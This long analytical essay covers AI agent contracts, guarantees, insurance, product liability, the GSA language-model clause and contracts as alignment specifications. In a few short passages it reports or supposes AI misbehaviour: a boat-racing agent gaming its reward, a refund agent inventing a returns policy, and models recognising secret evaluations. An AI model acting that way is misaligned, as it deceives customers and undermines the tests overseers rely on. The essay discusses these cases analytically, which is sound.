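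The retailer loses the same amount from misread foreign dates whether or not the seller tested the system on them before release. If the retailer wants a careless seller to pay more than a careful but unlucky one, it has to ask for the seller's testing records in the original contract.

Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, replied with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Their reply depends on renegotiation. The fines work only if the parties would pay them to an outsider, but just before payment both sides would do better to cancel the contract and split the money. A party that expects a share may then make a valid challenge fail. Maskin describes their result, and a similar one by Ilya Segal, as showing that with enough possible events the mechanisms leave the parties no better off than without a contract.

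Maskin answered that this holds only if the parties don't mind risk. Instead of paying a fixed fine, the loser of a challenge could face a coin toss, paying the other side $5 million on heads and receiving $5 million on tails. A company that dislikes risk would want to avoid the toss, but the other side gains nothing from it on average and so has no reason to make the challenge fail.

Maskin and Tirole seem to have the stronger mathematical argument, and Hart is uncomfortable with the assumptions his reply needs. But he points out that eighteen years after the paper appeared, he knows of nobody using such mechanisms, and he concludes that real parties aren't fully rational. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. *Unforeseen Contingencies*, which models two parties sharing a risk, adds another difficulty. If outcomes depend on very fine details,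 the parties may be able to calculate their average gains but not to describe the events that matter, even approximately.

An AI seller can use the central idea without challenges or coin tosses by promising to pay $80 for every error above 5% of decisions, whatever the cause. The reviewer labels 500 of the month's 10,000 decisions, so each sampled error above 25 represents 20 decisions and costs the seller $1,600. If the agent is 96% accurate, the seller would still pay about $490 a month on average, because some samples would contain more than 25 errors by chance. If accuracy fell to 90% in one month out of fifty, the seller would owe about $40,000 that month, raising the average to roughly $1,280. The seller could cover that by raising its $5,000 fee by about a quarter, without knowing anything about dates.

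This works because the parties can foresee the size of the loss. The payment system's limits cap what wrong refunds can cost. If the agent can also delete the customer database or send customers any message, neither side can sensibly estimate the worst month's losses, and the premise that they can foresee payoffs fails. The retailer therefore needs software limits on what the agent can do before it can get a good price for a promise that covers unnamed causes.

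### Paying only for results

Some sellers already charge by result. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges businesses $0.99 when its AI agent, Fin, resolves a customer's conversation. The customer may confirm the resolution with a reply like "Ok thanks", or Intercom may assume it if the customer leaves without asking for more help. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, Intercom deducts the charge. Stripe, which supplies Intercom's billing software, describes this pricing as aligned with the value users receive.

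The definition of a result matters more than the price. Intercom confirms that it charges for an assumed resolution when a frustrated customer leaves after Fin's answer. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. But under one setting, a conversation still counts as resolved if the customer asks for a person, is asked for more information and then stops replying.

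Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67%. At 99 cents per resolution, a retailer with 10,000 conversations a month would pay $6,633. If one in ten of the customers counted as resolved had actually given up, about $663 of that bill would be for failures. Those customers would include an overseas customer who believes the agent's misreading of 03/11 and leaves. A customer who receives an $80 refund in error will probably say thank you, so the retailer loses $80 and is also charged 99 cents for a resolution.

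Intercom has also widened what it charges for. An earlier version of its pricing page listed only resolutions. The company now also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer set up to end with a handoff to a person, and $9.99 when Fin identifies a promising sales lead. Intercom says that as Fin took on harder work, success was no longer a yes-or-no matter. That is reasonable, since gathering a customer's details before a person takes over is useful work. But a buyer that depends on the price per result should have its contract fix the definition of a billable result, because otherwise the seller can add to the list.

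Intercom has also offered a money-back guarantee. Under its *Fin Guarantee*, a new customer that has used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations can ask for its money back within 90 days of starting its subscription, without proving a fault or explaining its dissatisfaction. Maskin and Tirole mention a similar contract, in which the seller describes the product only after the event and the buyer either accepts it at the agreed price or rejects it and pays nothing.

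However, Intercom refunds only spending on Fin, up to $1 million. At 99 cents each, 250 conversations come to $247.50, and a customer would need more than a million conversations in 90 days to reach the maximum. The retailer with 6,700 resolutions a month could recover almost $20,000 after three months, but none of the money it had lost on wrong refunds. If its clerk didn't notice the misread dates until the fourth month, the retailer would recover nothing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also lists Fin in its marketplace, where the vendor's policy is that all fees are non-refundable except as required by law. A customer buying there should get written confirmation that the guarantee applies.

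A separate offer comes closer to a performance guarantee. On Fin's website, Intercom promises $1 million to customers in a special programme for high-volume users if they don't reach a resolution rate of 65%. The payment doesn't depend on how much the customer spent or why the agent fell short. But the promised rate is two percentage points below the average that Intercom reports, and it counts conversations as resolved when customers give up, so an agent could reach it while giving plenty of wrong answers.

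### Selling the finished service

A seller can go further and sell decisions on refund requests instead of access to an agent. The law firm Faegre Drinker recommends this model in *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026). The firm says most AI agents still come with standard software subscriptions, which usually promise only that the service will be available. Outsourcing companies, by contrast, normally accept responsibility for how well their staff do a client's work. Under Faegre Drinker's model, the seller likewise runs the agent itself and is responsible for the quality and speed of the work.

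When quality is hard to measure, Faegre Drinker suggests basing payment on savings, after subtracting what the customer spends checking the agent's work. If deciding refunds used to cost the retailer $30,000 a month, and it now pays $5,000 for the agent and $8,000 for clerks to check its work, it saves $17,000, not the $25,000 a seller might advertise. But savings don't measure accuracy, as the firm acknowledges, and an agent that refused valid claims would save even more.

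Hart's work on prisons suggests another difficulty with buying a finished service. A private prison company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards if its government contract doesn't specify their quality. A company paid per refund decision has a similar reason to switch to a cheaper model. The monthly audit would catch a fall in accuracy, but probably not a ruder tone or worse explanations.

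Sellers will also try to exclude some causes of failure. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* proposes, as Mayer Brown does, that each risk should fall on the party that controls it. The seller would be responsible for meeting the specification, and the customer for its own data, its modifications and any agreed human review it skips. Ordinary defects would stay under the contract's general cap, and the first remedy would be to correct them. The firm warns that a seller responsible for every consequence of its work becomes an insurer of decisions it can't control.

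The exclusion for "customer-supplied inputs" could undo a refund guarantee, because every request the agent reads comes from the retailer or its shoppers. A seller could blame the misread dates on the people who wrote them. The retailer should accept the exclusion only for records it specifically promised to keep accurate, such as its order database.

### What insurers will take on

An insurer can back the guarantee of a seller that is too small to pay claims itself. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, began insuring AI performance in 2018. The AI company promises its customer a stated level of performance, and Munich Re covers what the company owes if the system falls short. Munich Re examines the system beforehand to estimate the likelihood of a shortfall, which it can do only if the parties have already agreed on what to measure.

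Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in April 2025 for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. It gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A retailer would need to know how such a policy sets the starting figure. The agent misread foreign dates from its first day, so a policy that pays only for a decline might not cover those errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, links its insurance to audits against AIUC-1, a standard it developed. An audit can show that a seller has sensible safeguards, but like any other test, it can't easily cover abilities nobody has found.

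Meanwhile, ordinary business policies are starting to cover less AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and offences such as defamation that arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for the offences. An exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it to a policy, so two shops with the same insurer may have different cover.

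The exclusions matter less for wrong refunds than for what the agent tells customers, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover money a company gave away by mistake, even without an AI exclusion. *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), a guide from the insurance broker EPIC, reports that most large buyers are starting to require AI sellers to carry professional liability and cyber insurance, often in one policy. EPIC advises basing the amount of coverage on the worst plausible loss rather than the value of the contract.

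### One flaw, a thousand claims

Insurance works best when losses happen independently, and AI products that share a model may all fail together. Consider an insurer that backs 1,000 guarantees of $100,000 each, every one with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected loss is 1,000 × $100,000 × 0.01, or $1 million, whether or not the failures are related. The spread around that average depends on their correlation:

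σ = *L* · √(*n* · *p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ])

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly loss, *L* is the amount of each guarantee, *n* is the number of guarantees, *p* is the chance that each one fails, and ρ is the correlation between any two failures. A correlation of 0 means failures are unrelated, and 1 means all the guarantees fail together or none do.

| Correlation | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation |
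|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $0.31 million |
| 0.01 | $1 million | $1.04 million |
| 0.1 | $1 million | $3.16 million |
| 1 | $1 million | $9.95 million |

With independent failures, an insurer holding $2 million could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. If a single flaw triggers every guarantee, the insurer has a 1% chance a year of owing $100 million, and its $2 million would cover 2% of each customer's claim. Even a correlation of 0.1 between failures makes the standard deviation of total claims ten times as large as it is with independent failures.

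This changes what a guarantee should cost. If keeping money in reserve costs the insurer 5% a year, a $2 million reserve adds $100 to the price of each guarantee, bringing it to $1,100 before other expenses. A $100 million reserve adds $5,000, bringing the price to $6,000. Customers who pay only $1,100 aren't really protected against a shared flaw, because that price pays for only the smaller reserve.

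Nobody knows how strongly AI agents' failures are correlated. The earlier finding that two copies of one model usually failed together suggests that the correlation is high among customers of the same seller. Insuring several sellers spreads the risk less than it appears to if all their agents run on Claude. An insurer could limit its total coverage for any one model, or ask sellers to release each new version to fifty customers before the rest.

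When many shops share a flaw, finding it at one can also protect all the others. If the first retailer to notice the misread dates reports them within a week, the seller can correct the instructions everywhere before most of the losses occur. A guarantee could therefore require prompt reporting, though this wouldn't help against a fault that does all its damage in one night.

### Liability that no contract can remove

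Companies can divide losses between themselves largely as they choose, but their contracts can't take away other people's rights. The European Union's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they took reasonable care. A contract can't exclude or limit this liability.

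Under the directive, people can claim only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work; and loss of data that isn't used for work. A wrongly refused refund is a purely financial loss, so it isn't covered. A retailer can't use the directive to recover its own losses either. The directive matters more for a product like an AI heating controller that overheats a boiler and burns down a kitchen.

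A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale affects the product. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of the heating controller couldn't escape liability just because the controller had learned the dangerous setting in the customer's home.

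Updates extend the manufacturer's responsibility. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect came from software or an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A seller that controls a hosted model will have trouble arguing that its responsibility ended when it sold the product.

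The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The maker has to show that the defect could not have been found with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product, or while the product remained under its control. The standard is objective, so the maker's own ignorance isn't enough. If researchers had published a test that would have exposed the dangerous setting, the maker probably couldn't use the defence just because it had never run the test. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product, within limits.

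For AI, much will depend on how courts interpret what was discoverable. In hindsight, someone can nearly always find a prompt that exposes the failure, so little of the defence would remain if courts treated every such prompt as discoverable. But counting only prompts that someone had already used would excuse makers who barely looked for failures. The injured person has one advantage over the retailer, because the company that trained the model may be liable to them as the maker of a component, even if its contract with the controller's maker disclaims every warranty.

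### The company that deploys the agent

A retailer is also responsible to its own customers for what its agent tells them. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page stating that Air Canada didn't give bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction afterwards and was refused.

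In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for that information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, which interest and fees brought to C$812.02.

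The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning didn't depend on how the chatbot worked or why it made the mistake. Air Canada had given it no information about either. The tribunal considered only what the company had told the customer, whether the customer reasonably relied on it, and how much money the customer lost as a result.

Suppose the refund agent tells 300 customers that they have 90 days to return a lamp, when the retailer's policy allows 30. If each customer has a good claim for $80, the retailer owes $24,000. It can try to recover that amount, which is under the $60,000 cap, from the seller if the contract covers what the agent tells customers. If the 95% promise covers only decisions to approve or refuse refunds, the retailer will have no claim under that promise.

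## Contract terms that prescribe a model's behaviour

The retailer could close that gap with a clause requiring the agent to tell customers the truth. The US government now puts such a clause in its contracts for language models. GSA, its purchasing agency, published drafts of clause 552.239-7001 in March and June 2026. According to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, GSA announced the final version on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October.

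The GSA clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature. It takes precedence over a seller's terms of service where the two conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it therefore works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

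### Where the duty came from

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be truthful when asked for facts or analysis, and it must be ideologically neutral. The order also tells agencies to make vendors pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles.

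The White House budget office followed with a memo in December 2025. The memo requires agencies to obtain enough information from vendors to judge whether a model complies, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Agencies must also address compliance in their contracts, so GSA had to turn the two principles into contract terms.

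Truthfulness is easier to put in a contract than neutrality. If a pensions chatbot gives the wrong filing deadline, an arbitrator can look up the right one, but there is no comparable reference for neutrality. An agency could ask a model for speeches for and against a tax and compare their length and tone, but two honest reviewers might disagree about whether a difference showed bias or reflected the evidence.

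### Promising a result or an effort

GSA changed the strength of the duty twice. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the principles. The June draft dropped those words and required contractors to "ensure" compliance. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins warned in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that a contractor could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to its AI provider's commercial practices. The final text requires "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first.

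A seller that promises a result is in breach if the result doesn't occur, however hard it tried, whereas a seller that promises an effort is in breach only if it did less than a reasonable company would have done in its position. Suppose the pensions chatbot answers 50,000 factual questions a month and 99% of its answers are true. Under a literal reading of "ensure", the contractor has broken its promise 500 times that month. Under "reasonable efforts", the 500 false answers are only evidence of a breach, and the agency has to show what the contractor should have done differently.

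The software industry mainly objected that nobody could keep the June promise. The trade association BSA argued in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that models are "inherently probabilistic" and that no one can guarantee their factual accuracy. It asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. A statistical target would answer this objection, as it does in private contracts. But GSA set no target, so the final clause regulates the contractor's conduct without guaranteeing any level of performance.

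An effort clause has the advantage, when failures are discovered late, that a seller can breach it by not looking for defects. Under the American Law Institute's warranty against known defects, a seller can benefit from not looking. If the retailer had an effort clause, it could argue that any sensible seller would have tested a few foreign dates before supplying a shop with customers abroad. The seller would have a much better defence if the fault appeared only under a very unusual combination of conditions.

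The disadvantage is that the seller holds most of the evidence. The retailer needs only a sample of decisions to prove a missed result, but to prove a lack of effort it needs the seller's test records and probably an expert to say what other companies do. The GSA clause helps a little because it requires contractors to supply documentation and testing methods on request.

The final wording also leaves one duty unclear. It lists what the contractor must make reasonable efforts to achieve, followed by a clause under which the contractor, or perhaps the model, "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An agency could argue that the second "must" makes acknowledging uncertainty a promised result. The contractor would reply that the whole sentence requires only reasonable efforts.

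### What industry won

Many contractors sell products built on models they don't control. Palantir, which supplies data platforms to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It said it was "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for everything another company's probabilistic system does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia was concerned instead about publishers of free models who never see government data and have no contract with the government, because the draft would have passed duties down to them.

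GSA accepted much of this. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the contractor must make "best efforts" to vet them. It also excludes tools that contractors use only internally. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgments. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted that change with "Hallelujah" in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*.

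| Term | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure for accuracy |
| Access to a successor model | Reasonable effort to give 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | The same, with an exception when another company withdraws the model |
| Notice of worse behaviour | Within seven days of identifying the change | The same |
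| Government tests of the live system | Contractor must provide the tools | Contractor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Industry mostly succeeded in limiting what contractors must do, but had less success limiting the government's powers. BSA wanted GSA to replace the government's own benchmarks with widely accepted public ones, but the government kept the right to run its own and gained broader power to suspend a model.

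### When the model changes

The right to try a successor model is most useful to an agency that already has its test cases. Thirty calendar days include about 21 working days, so a clerk who labels 60 cases a day could check about 1,260 answers. The 15 days for a minor version allow about 660. If the old and new models disagree on 4% of requests and the clerk reviews only those, 660 reviews cover 16,500 requests. An agency that starts writing its test on the first day may well not have it ready before the trial period ends. The March draft didn't define "major" and "minor", and developers number their models as they like.

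The final clause makes an exception for contractors that don't control the model. As Zava explains, such a contractor must pass on the developer's withdrawal notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. On 30 September, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would withdraw Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the clause had covered an agent built on that model, the agency would have heard by 7 October, leaving 54 days to prepare. The contractor can perform this duty because forwarding a notice doesn't require control over Anthropic.

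The seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor with poor monitoring can give notice late without breaking the rule. In the case of Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025, a notice sent seven days after identification could have come weeks after the first bad answer.

The second weakness matters more for abilities and failures found after release. The duty applies only to a change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or that weakens safeguards. It doesn't apply if a researcher finds a prompt that makes an unchanged model invent court cases, or to the refund agent's trouble with 03/11, which was there from the first day. Contractors must separately report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, but a newly discovered fault isn't a violation if they had made reasonable efforts. A private buyer could fix this by requiring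 notice of any newly discovered flaw that affects its stated work, whether or not the model has changed.

### Tests the seller doesn't see

The government can find such faults itself, because the final clause allows it to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can test the system as configured for its users, which would also expose faults in the filters, instructions and servers around the model.

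Under the March draft, the government did not have to disclose its benchmarks. The June draft required disclosure only when the government took action against the contractor on the grounds that the AI was biased. Secrecy makes it harder for a seller to train a model to pass the test. The March draft also classed the benchmarks as government data, which contractors may not use for training. Without such a ban, the seller could train on the questions from each run, because the agency has to send them through the seller's system.

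Repeatable secret tests are a fairly strong reply to the sceptic's claim that the parties must agree on the test when they sign. When the retailer's clerk notices the misread dates, the retailer can write a hundred foreign-date requests that afternoon, run them the next morning, and run them again after every update. The contract doesn't have to mention dates, because it gives the retailer a right to test things nobody had thought of when it was signed.

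Sellers have a reasonable complaint about this. BSA argued that companies can't build products to a specification they aren't allowed to see, and that different agencies will judge the same product inconsistently. A seller also can't price the risk of failing a test if the buyer can decide later what it measures and what score passes.

Frequent testing also produces false failures. Suppose a model meets the agency's standard, but each weekly run has a 5% chance of failing it through bad luck. The chance of at least one false failure in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95^52), so an agency that could suspend a model after a single failed run would very likely have an excuse to do so within the year. If the agency has to confirm each failure with a second set of fresh questions, the chance of a confirmed false failure falls to about 12%.

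Models may also detect that secret questions are a test, so an agency would do better to base them on real questions and send them at ordinary times through ordinary accounts.

A private contract could keep the test questions secret while settling the rules in advance. The parties might agree on the subjects, the pass mark and how often the buyer may test. The buyer could lodge each set of questions with a neutral expert before running it, so that the seller could later confirm that nobody had picked the questions after seeing the model's answers. If the model failed on a subject added after signing, the contract could give the seller 30 days to repair it and require payment only if the repair failed.

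The GSA clause handles the seller's risk differently. It gives the government wide freedom to test and caps the contractor's liability for removing a failed system, at $500,000 on a $2 million order. That liability covers only removal, so a pensioner who missed a deadline because of a false answer gets nothing. This seems a sensible exchange for a buyer that mainly wants to stop using a bad model, but the retailer, which loses $80 on every wrongful approval, also needs a payment for errors.

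Suspension can be a serious penalty even without damages. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the expanded agreement gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude, charged by use with no minimum purchase. An agency that stops using Claude on those terms also stops paying for it. The threat of suspension is weaker if the agency has rebuilt its work around the model and has no replacement ready.

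The least convincing part is the power to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and feared it could become a pretext for rejecting a company. A secret benchmark makes such a rejection harder to challenge, because the contractor can't see whether the questions were fair. The secrecy hardly matters for questions about filing deadlines, since anyone can check a disputed answer afterwards.

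### Refusals and "all lawful purposes"

The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or AI provider's "discretionary policies". It added that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights.

Those two sentences are difficult to apply together. A refusal can come from training, or from a filter or standing instruction outside the model, which a contractor may be able to remove in an afternoon. If a developer trained its model to decline certain requests because company policy forbids them, the refusal is arguably based on that policy, so the contractor has broken the first sentence. But under the second, the government can't make the contractor retrain the model. A user who sees only "I can't help with that" can't tell which kind of refusal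 it was. By June GSA had removed both the ban and the broad licence, and Pullin and colleagues report that the government's licence now covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract.

The March draft appeared just after the Department of Defense and Anthropic fell out over almost the same wording. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the dispute reportedly began with an ultimatum that Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After it refused to drop them, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

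The Pentagon said that it had no intention of doing either thing, and that the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. There is a strong democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's managers. A commander also can't negotiate an exception to a usage policy in the middle of an operation. Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without a person. It also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because the law hadn't caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally obtained records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

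Anthropic's objection about weapons is partly a claim about performance. A seller that believes its model will fail at a task has good reason to exclude that task from its conditions of use, as a maker of automated cars excludes driving in snow. But the contract could allow every lawful use and guarantee performance only on a list of tested ones, leaving the Pentagon to bear the risk for the others. That would answer the objection only if the Pentagon were the one harmed when a weapon hit the wrong target. It wouldn't answer Anthropic's objection about surveillance, which is that the model might work well.

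Anthropic sued in March 2026. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related Pentagon designation. By 27 October, GSA was expanding its agreement with the company, so the order to stop using Claude no longer kept it out of federal purchasing. The discount in that agreement doesn't settle which military uses Anthropic must allow.

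### Published rules as promises

Developers also publish accounts of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A buyer might reasonably ask whether these are promises it can enforce. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should "basically never lie". Has Anthropic broken a promise if the refund agent invents a returns policy to calm an angry customer?

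The wording makes it hard to treat these rules as express warranties. "Should" expresses an aim, and "basically" leaves room for exceptions. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as the *intended* behaviour of its models, and its 2025 versions admit that production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, warns that parts of it may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". It also covers only the company's mainstream Claude models, and not some that it trains for specialised uses. (Whether training can make a model follow such a document at all is a separate, technical question.)

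A customer of OpenAI has a slightly better argument, because OpenAI gives a warranty about its documentation. If the Model Spec counts as documentation, OpenAI might breach the warranty if a model regularly did the opposite of what the Spec prescribes. OpenAI would answer that the Spec can't be a promise that its models comply, because OpenAI admits in it that they fall short. It would also point to its disclaimer of accuracy.

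Some statements about these documents are much firmer. "We train our models using this document" is a claim about what the developer does, so its truth doesn't depend on what the model later says to a customer. The documents may also be useful evidence under an effort clause. If a developer's rules call for admitting uncertainty, but it never tested whether its model did so, an agency could use those rules to show what the developer itself considered reasonable.

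The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act on false claims even where no contract contains them. In April 2025 it accused Workado of exaggerating the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The FTC said this was because the underlying model had been trained, or at least fine-tuned, for academic writing.

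The final order, issued that August, bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company also had to keep that evidence and write to its customers about the settlement. The order applies to Workado alone, but it shows how the FTC treats an accuracy figure that leaves out its conditions of use. A seller that tested its refund agent on American receipts and advertised it as "95% accurate" to shops worldwide would take a similar risk.

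This rule treats late discovery differently than a warranty does. If a seller had good evidence for its 95% claim in May and a researcher finds a serious fault in September, the seller hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, although it would have to stop repeating the claim. Under a warranty, it could owe money for the errors made all summer. The retailer can't sue under the FTC's statute, which only the agency enforces.

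A developer's published rules would be much easier to enforce if the buyer copied the ones it needs into its contract. A retailer, for example, could attach a dated copy so that later revisions don't change the deal. It could also replace "basically never lie" with a limit that a reviewer can check by counting, such as a promise from the seller that no more than 5 in 1,000 sampled conversations will contain a false statement about the returns policy.

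## Whether a contract could serve as an alignment specification

The seller could also use that limit on false statements as an instruction to the agent or a target for training it. The contract would then work as an alignment specification, a written account of how an AI system should behave that developers use to train or test it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are examples. A company that has already negotiated a detailed contract on what its agent must do might question whether it needs a separate specification.

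### Instructions with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared contracts with reward functions. A reward function gives a learning system a score for each action in each situation, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Designers can only score the situations they think of. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the boat circled to hit the targets that gave points, without finishing the race.

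Economists' explanations for gaps in contracts mostly apply to reward functions too. One difference is that a contract may leave out rudeness because a court couldn't verify it, while a reward function may leave it out because nobody knows how to train for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Incomplete contracts between people work fairly well because law and custom add terms that nobody wrote down. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the vase doesn't affect its reward. A person hired on the same terms walks round the vase, because she expects to pay for it or lose the job if she breaks it, and she would probably feel ashamed.

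Penalizing the robot for breaking vases would fix only this case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that listing all human norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for treating injured people, the worker should perhaps let the vase break, unless those people consider it sacred. An AI system would instead need to predict whether the community would condemn an action, and count any predicted condemnation against it when choosing what to do.

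They offered this as a conjecture in 2018, and the prediction part has since become much easier. A current language model can usually explain why a mover shouldn't break a vase. A model running as an agent is less certain to act on that explanation when its instructions reward something else.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a weak point in the comparison. A worker has her own interests, while an AI system in principle has only the goals its designers chose, so it shouldn't need incentives to cooperate. They answer that any difference between the stated reward and what people want still creates a conflict. OpenAI's boat, for example, exploited its stated reward as a contractor might exploit a loophole, though it had no hostility toward OpenAI.

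### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that the contract's terms can be the specification. The seller would train the refund agent to decide 95% of requests correctly, request no payment above $200 and make at most 5 false statements in 1,000 conversations. The seller would need no other description of how the agent should behave.

On the weak claim, the contract's terms supply tests and limits for a separate specification. The developer's constitution and the retailer's refund policy would describe how the agent should behave. The 95% figure would be the test of the result, and the $200 ceiling would still apply if the specification failed.

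The strong claim has some appeal because two companies with opposed interests have argued over every term of the contract, and one of them pays if the agent falls short. Nobody pays a customer when a model departs from its developer's published rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

### Whom the contract binds and protects

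A contract binds the companies that sign it and imposes no duties on the AI system. If the refund agent lies to a customer, the seller may owe damages. Even the GSA clause, which prescribes how a model should answer, places the duty on the contractor.

An agent can help its seller keep a contract that the agent hasn't signed, much as human staff do. A shop assistant hasn't signed her employer's contracts with its suppliers and has probably never read them. Her employer turns them into instructions, and a seller can do the same for an agent. This depends on the agent following its instructions about as reliably as a decent employee would, which researchers have begun to measure.

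The parties also write a contract to protect themselves. The retailer and the seller might both save money if the agent kept asking customers for more photographs until they gave up, and their contract need not forbid this. Companies can't contract out of consumer protection or fraud law, as a defender of the strong claim could reply, but that protection comes from public law, and a specification copied from the contract alone would omit it.

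### Taking the missing rules from law

Several legal scholars want to build that law into AI systems directly. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) proposes using legal informatics, the computational study of law, to align AI with people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can do computer work as competently as human experts. Because such agents could also do things that would be illegal if a person did them, the paper argues that developers should design them to obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that before a government gives agents any of its powers, it should verify that they obey the law, even when instructed not to.

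*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) describes three ways to use law in AI alignment. Developers can train systems to comply with legal rules, for example so that an agent marketing a product doesn't make fraudulent claims. They can borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation for cases the rules don't settle. And they can use legal concepts as models for building trust and cooperation between AI systems and people.

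Kolt and colleagues argue mainly that law is more legitimate than today's AI specifications, because democratic legislatures make law through procedures that citizens can inspect and change, while companies write the specifications, often with little public input. They call legal compliance a "lower bound" and don't expect it to replace other kinds of alignment or the regulation of AI companies.

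Somebody still has to choose which law applies. Suppose the retailer is in Ohio, the agent runs on a server in Ireland, and a customer in Germany wants to return a lamp bought online in a sale. The retailer's policy allows no refunds on sale goods, but European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within fourteen days. Kolt and colleagues note that the choice could depend on the location of the system, its servers, developer, deployer or user. They also note that concepts such as criminal intent may not suit AI systems.

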